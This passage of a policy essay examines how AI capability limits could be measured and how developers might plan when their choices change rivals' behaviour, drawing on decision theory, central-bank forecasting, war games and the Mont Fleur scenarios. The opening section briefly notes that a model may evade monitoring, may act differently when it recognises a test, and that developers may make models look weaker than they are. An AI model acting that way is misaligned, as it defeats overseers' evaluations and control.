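A measure of overall capability covers the finished model, so a developer can't avoid a limit on it by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In the invented example, a capability limit of 115 would apply however the developer divided its budget. The other two measures more directly track the dangers the limit is meant to address. A model that can evade monitoring is a risk even if its general scores are modest, and a rapid speedup of research is the first sign of the self-improvement that Kaplan doesn't want to happen without human oversight.

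People can also distort each of these. Developers already compete on benchmarks and may tune their models to score well on them. A limit would give them the opposite incentive, to make a model look weaker than it is. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test of its ability to evade monitoring, and Pachocki expects such recognition to become more common.

The speedup of research is hard to measure, even when everyone tries to be accurate. METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions, and only part of that increase came from AI. If a treaty or law set the limit at a twofold speedup, two evaluators could use the same records and one could find Anthropic well below the limit while the other found it well above. Developers would have to agree on how to calculate the speedup as well as on the limit,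 and give evaluators enough access to do the calculation. Under the terms Anthropic set in the autumn, it could have withheld the records on which the result depended.

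## Planning methods for odds that depend on the plan

The system of shared limits that many AI employees asked for in 2026 doesn't exist yet, so each developer still has to choose its own plan and allow for how others will respond. The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to list the possible states of the world, give each a probability and pick the plan with the best average result. If *v*(*x*, *s*) is the value of plan *x* in state *s*, the planner looks for the highest

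sum over all states of *p*(*s*) × *v*(*x*, *s*)

The standard models in operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems, assume that the probability *p*(*s*) of a state is the same for every plan. Pantuso and Hewitt (2025) call this assumption fundamental in *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*. If the plan influences the state, the planner has to replace *p*(*s*) with *p*(*s* | *x*), the probability of the state given the plan. Researchers call this decision-dependent uncertainty.

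### A release decision

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and can release it now or hold it for six months. Its main rival may stay slow or speed up. The payoffs are invented and count both the developer's income and the safety of the outcome.

| Developer's choice | Rival stays slow | Rival speeds up | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Hold back | 7 | 1 | 4 |

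In a standard scenario exercise, the developer would release. Releasing is better in both columns, so it has the higher average at any odds, as long as the odds are the same for both plans.

But a release may provoke the rival. Suppose the rival speeds up with probability 0.8 after a release and 0.3 if the developer holds back. Then

releasing is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

holding back is worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.2

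Holding back is now the better plan, even though it has the lower payoff in both columns.

A developer that judged its options by the current odds would never discover this. While it holds back, it sees a 0.3 chance that the rival will speed up, so releasing seems to be worth 7.6. Once it releases, the chance rises to 0.8 and releasing is worth only 3.6. At the new odds, holding back seems to be worth just 2.2, so the developer sees no reason to regret its choice. In the terms of performative prediction, releasing is stable but holding back is optimal.

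The developer can do the correct calculation by hand for two plans, but a company with thousands of possible plans needs a computer. Pantuso and Hewitt developed a method for problems such as that of a manufacturer whose choice of factories affects how reliable its supply will be. They sort the plans into groups, each with its own probabilities. The computer picks a plan, calculates its average cost under the probabilities that plan brings about, and applies the result only to other plans in the same group. It repeats this until no remaining plan could be cheaper.

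### Why the best plan in every scenario can be the wrong one

Decision theorists call an option dominant if it gives a better result than the alternatives in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam to show the danger of relying on dominance. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he doesn't study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

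The philosopher Robert Nozick used a table much like the one for the release decision, in which one act yields 10 or 4 and the other yields 8 or 3. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) explain that a planner can trust dominance in such a table only if the planner can divide the possible states so that the choice doesn't affect their probabilities and one option is still better in all of them. Leonard Savage's decision theory gave each state a single probability, so it could only describe odds that the choice didn't change. Richard Jeffrey later added a second table, which gives the probability of each state under each act.

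Scenario planners often look for factors that are independent of each other, but those factors can still depend on the planner's own decisions. For a set of AI scenarios aimed at policymakers, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reduced 25 factors to nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. Each could be true or false, and the researchers narrowed the 512 combinations to ten initial storylines. Two of the factors are whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer leads by at least a year, and a frontier developer influences both.

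The developer can fix its table by listing how the rival might react to a release, instead of what the rival will end up doing. The same odds are consistent with three possible types of rival, with a 0.2 chance that it stays slow whatever happens, a 0.5 chance that it speeds up only after a release, and a 0.3 chance that it speeds up regardless.

| Developer's choice | Always slow (0.2) | Follows a release (0.5) | Always speeds up (0.3) | Average |
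|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Hold back | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5.2 |

The developer's choice doesn't affect which type of rival it faces, so these columns have fixed probabilities, and releasing is no longer better in all of them. The philosopher David Lewis called such states dependency hypotheses, because each specifies how the things a person cares about depend on what the person does. A company that already uses scenarios could adopt this approach by writing one about a rival that follows its lead and another about a rival that ignores it.

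Some uncertainties don't need this treatment. Convergence Analysis describes how Anthropic once planned for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases of how hard it is to make AI safe. The technical difficulty is mostly a fact about the technology, which a developer can discover but not choose. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed separating such factors from those that a choice may influence. The planner calculates each option's average result for every combination of the fixed factors, letting the other odds vary with the option. The planner then averages those results over the combinations, using the same probabilities for every option.

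### Influence and coincidence

The probabilities in the calculation have to reflect what the plan causes. A record of past releases, like past forecasts, may not show this. If the rival usually sped up after a release only because both companies received new chips at about the same time, holding back a release won't slow the rival down.

Schmidtz and Wright describe a case of Nozick's with this structure. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu had an inheritable disease genetically linked to a taste for academic work, and Tom didn't. Joe would like to be an academic but considers becoming an athlete, because athletes are less likely to be Stu's children. Choosing a career for that reason would be absurd, since it can't change who his father is.

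A developer often won't know which explanation is right. Schmidtz and Wright suggest treating the causal question itself as the uncertain state. In the release example, suppose the rival speeds up with probability 0.55 if the developer has no influence on it. Releasing is then better by 1.9, but if the influence is real, holding back is better by 1.6. The developer should therefore hold back only if it is more than about 54 percent confident that its release would provoke the rival.

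The confidence required depends on the stakes. Someone who isn't sure whether smoking causes cancer loses a small pleasure by quitting but risks an early death by continuing, so a modest suspicion is reason enough to quit. If a race threatened a catastrophe, the payoff from a release that provoked the rival would be far lower than 2, and much weaker evidence could reasonably lead a developer to hold back.

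### Decisions that change when a planner learns

Operations researchers also use the term decision-dependent uncertainty for cases where a choice affects when the planner learns something. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) calls this a decision-dependent information structure and distinguishes it from decision-dependent probabilities. Pantuso and Hewitt give the example of an oil company deciding which gas reservoirs to explore and when. Drilling shows how much gas a reservoir holds but doesn't change the amount.

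According to *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019), most work in this field deals with the timing of information rather than choices that alter the odds. Frontier developers face both problems. If the developer in the example could learn its rival's type before deciding, it would hold back against a follower and release otherwise, for an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.1. That is 0.9 more than it gets by holding back without the information, so it should give up at most 0.9 to find out.

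The developer might try a limited release to a few customers and watch the response. If this lowered its payoff by 0.5 but revealed the rival's type for certain, the developer would still average 5.6, more than the 5.2 it would average without the trial. But a rival can react to a trial, whereas gas doesn't react to a drill. If the trial provoked a follower to speed up one time in five, the average would fall to 5.1, and the developer would do better to skip the trial.

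The trial also might not show whether a full release would make a rival speed up. The rival might ignore a small trial but respond to a full release, or it might be planning to speed up anyway. The models in *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* allow for tests that give only partial information, which seems closer to what a developer could learn.

### When the probabilities are guesses

A real developer would have to guess both 0.8 and 0.3, but it can at least work out how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the decision. If *h* is the probability that the rival speeds up when the developer holds back, a release has to raise that probability by more than

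(3 − 2*h*) / 8

for holding back to be better. When *h* is 0.3, the increase has to exceed 30 percentage points. When *h* is 0.7, it has to exceed 20 points, so the rival would have to be more than 90 percent likely to speed up after a release. A manager who wants to release can therefore win the argument by insisting that the rival will probably race anyway.

Planners can also use a range of probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) gives each plan its own set of possible distributions. For example, the rival might speed up with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 after a release, and between 0.2 and 0.4 otherwise. The planner finds the worst average outcome for each plan within its set, then chooses the plan whose worst average is highest.

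| Developer's choice | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Hold back | 4.6 | 5.8 |

Under this rule, the developer holds back. A developer that compared only the worst outcome of each option, 2 for releasing and 1 for holding back, would release.

These ranges are guesses too, and widening them can reverse the answer. If the developer knew nothing about either probability, each could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest averages would be 2 and 1, and the rule would favour releasing. The method makes the developer less dependent on exact figures, but the developer still needs some evidence that a release makes a difference.

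Larger models contain more such guesses. Convergence Analysis describes a model by Clarke and colleagues with 26 factors that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, either directly or through each other. A planner can represent a strategy as a change to one factor and trace its effects through the rest, as planning requires when the plan changes the odds. But an error in one assumed connection can spread to the factors that depend on it. Managers using a small table with two contested numbers can at least see what they disagree about.

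### How central banks forecast their own policy

Central banks have long forecast things that they influence. The interest rates they set affect inflation, and their forecasts affect what investors expect. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared how seven central banks handle this.

The Bank of England bases its main forecast on the path of interest rates that financial markets expect. This spares the members of its Monetary Policy Committee from announcing their intentions, but it means the forecast may assume a policy they don't expect to follow. The forecast can also go out of date immediately, because a decision that surprises the markets changes the path they expect.

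In November 2022 the Bank forecast a long recession, largely because its forecast used the interest rates that markets expected, which were probably higher than the committee expected. The governor told reporters that the recession would be much shallower if rates stayed constant, and that the committee's view was closer to that assumption. The recession never came. An AI developer that publishes a forecast of what will happen "if current trends continue" can mislead people in the same way if it doesn't intend to continue those trends.

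Norway's Norges Bank, Sweden's Riksbank and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand publish forecasts of their own interest rates and use them in their economic forecasts. Policymakers approve these rate forecasts, so the public can see what each bank expects to do and what it thinks will follow. Staff at the banks told Bernanke that people treat the published rates as forecasts, not promises. Markets clearly respond to the forecasts but sometimes disagree with them. This evidence on credibility is encouraging, but it comes from the banks themselves.

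There is little sign that this practice makes the forecasts more accurate. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, of forecasts of inflation one year ahead. (Bernanke uses the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.)

| Central bank | Interest rates assumed in the forecast | 2015–19 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norges Bank | Its own forecast, published | 1.02 | 3.63 |
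| Riksbank | Its own forecast, published | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Its own forecast, published | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Bank of Canada | Its staff's forecast, unpublished | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Bank of England | Market expectations | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | Market expectations | 0.67 | 4.99 |

The Riksbank had the smallest errors in the calm years and the largest during the surge in inflation, so the choice of interest rate path evidently wasn't the main influence on accuracy. The countries also faced different shocks. An older study that Bernanke cites found that the Bank of England's forecasts were about equally accurate whether they assumed constant rates or the market's path, but the study had no forecasts based on the Bank's own path to compare. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with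 common benchmarks, despite large recent errors.

The better argument for publishing the planned policy is that the forecast then describes what policymakers really expect. Bernanke saw this advantage but did not formally recommend that the Bank of England publish its own rate path. He worried that such a path would give very strong guidance at times when the committee might prefer to give none. He recommended instead that the Bank regularly compare alternative scenarios, including some with different interest rates, and publish the most useful ones.

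The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. Danske Bank's *Bank of England Review* (2026) reports that the Bank presented three scenarios in July 2026, as it had in April. The central scenario was based on energy prices and their knock-on effects on inflation, so it mainly described outside conditions rather than a policy choice. Some economists doubt that more scenarios will help. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell, Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that scenario-based guidance on interest rates might raise risk premia, the extra return investors demand for bearing uncertainty.

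### A separate forecast for each policy

A frontier developer could, as central banks do, publish one forecast for each plan it is considering and state which plan it expects to follow. It might estimate when its rivals will automate AI research if it releases its next model in March, then make a second estimate for a September release. Readers could then see how much influence the company thinks it has. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that developers go as fast as the technology allows, and they would be more informative alongside dates for an agreed slowdown.

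The developer would have to disclose plans that it normally keeps secret. It would also need to estimate how rivals respond, and central banks have a large advantage here. The Bank of England makes eight interest rate decisions a year, has decades of data on their effects and doesn't compete with anyone to set the rate. A developer has only a few major releases to learn from.

It is also impossible to check the forecasts fully afterwards. If the developer releases in March, it can compare its forecast for a March release with what happens, but nobody can observe what would have happened had it waited. A developer that wants to release could therefore publish an alarming forecast for waiting with little risk of being proved wrong. Outside forecasters with no stake in the decision could make both estimates, which would reduce the bias, but they couldn't observe the outcome of the rejected option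 either.

Publication could also change the rival's behaviour. If the rival learns that the developer will stay slow as long as the rival does, it has a reason to cooperate. But it may also learn that it can get concessions by threatening to speed up.

### People playing the rivals

In a strategic game, people take the parts of competing companies or governments and respond to each other's moves. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a response in advance, because the team playing the rival decides how to respond. The game can reveal reactions the planners had not considered.

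In September 1964, senior American officials and officers played Sigma II, a war game about Vietnam. The players representing North Vietnam responded to American bombing by escalating the war. Despite this warning, the United States began sustained bombing the following March, and North Vietnam escalated as it had in the game.

Some experimental evidence suggests that role-playing improves predictions. In forecasting researcher Kesten Green's 2002 study of six real conflicts, 64 percent of predictions from role-playing were correct, compared with 37 percent of game theorists' predictions and 28 percent of those made with unaided judgement. However, the conflicts had a short list of possible decisions, which makes prediction easier than in a contest over new technology.

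Games need players who understand what the rivals know and want, and they need several teams to play the same situation. Suppose a company runs 20 games, with a release in ten of them, and the rival speeds up in eight of the games with a release and three of the games without one. These results match the probabilities in the release example, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability that the rival speeds up runs from about 0.49 to 0.94 with a release and from about 0.11 to 0.60 without one. The ranges overlap, and releasing is the better choice for some of the probabilities within them.

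More games would narrow the ranges but would only measure how the players behave. A company's own staff may play a rival as more aggressive than it really is, or assume it thinks as they do. They may also take risks that a real executive would avoid, because they lose nothing if the game ends in disaster. A developer can use games to find possible reactions and prepare for them, but it should be wary of treating the share of games in which something happened as the probability that it will happen.

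### Working backwards from a goal

Energy researchers in the 1970s and early 1980s developed a method that John Robinson named backcasting. Planners describe a future they want and work back to the present to find the steps that would lead to it. A government might start with an energy system that burns no coal in 2050 and ask what it would have to build by 2040 and 2030.

This suits a planner with influence, because it treats the future as something to bring about. AI policy researchers do something similar when they write what Convergence Analysis calls theories of victory, which are accounts of how the world avoids an existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis suggests that a good theory of victory should keep lowering the risk over time. If the risk stayed at 1 percent a year, a catastrophe would be about 63 percent likely within a century.

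Planners have to agree on the goal before they can start, and competing developers may not agree. They also need to estimate how likely others are to do their part. If a path depends on five decisions by other companies or governments, and each has an 80 percent chance of going well if the earlier ones did, the path has about a 33 percent chance of succeeding.

Choosing the most attractive goal can also be a mistake. In the release example, the best outcome, worth 10, is releasing while the rival stays slow. A developer that worked backwards from that outcome would plan a release, but the rival stays slow only 20 percent of the time after a release. Backcasting can show which steps are necessary for a good outcome, but the planner still has to compare the odds of reaching that outcome with the odds of reaching a more modest one.

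### Scenarios written by people who can change the outcome

Van der Heijden's multinational took South Africa's political futures as given when it decided whether to stay. In 1991 and 1992, a group of 22 South Africans discussed similar futures, but as people who could influence them. They included members of the African National Congress (ANC), trade unionists, business executives and academics. Adam Kahane, who had worked on scenarios at Shell, led the workshops at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town.

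The group wrote four short stories about the next ten years:

- **Ostrich.** The white government refuses to negotiate a real settlement.
- **Lame Duck.** A weak transitional government tries to please everyone and decides little.
- **Icarus.** A popular new government spends far more than it can afford, and the economy crashes.
- **Flight of the Flamingos.** The country makes gradual progress that includes everyone.

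The participants presented the stories to political parties, companies and community groups, and a newspaper published them. Kahane later called this approach transformative scenario planning. People from different sides study the situation together, write stories about what could happen, and then work out how they can change it. They don't have to agree on a plan or even on a goal at the start.

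For AI, the participants would have to include senior people from several leading developers and from the American and Chinese governments. That would be hard to arrange, and developers' lawyers would worry about antitrust law if the discussion turned to release dates. But a group like this might change the odds, which the other methods can only estimate. If talks convinced the rival in the release example that the developer would hold back, and the rival's chance of speeding up anyway fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the value of holding back would rise from 5.2 to 6.4.

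The talks could also fail, or make things worse if a participant used them to learn how far behind its competitors were. A developer deciding whether to take part would have to guess how much difference the talks would make, and the South African case offers only limited guidance. Two of the Mont Fleur participants, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later became finance minister and governor of the central bank, and the ANC government controlled its spending much more tightly than the government in the Icarus story. The workshops may have helped persuade them to limit spending, but so may the large debts the government inherited, pressure from investors and the collapse of the Soviet Union.
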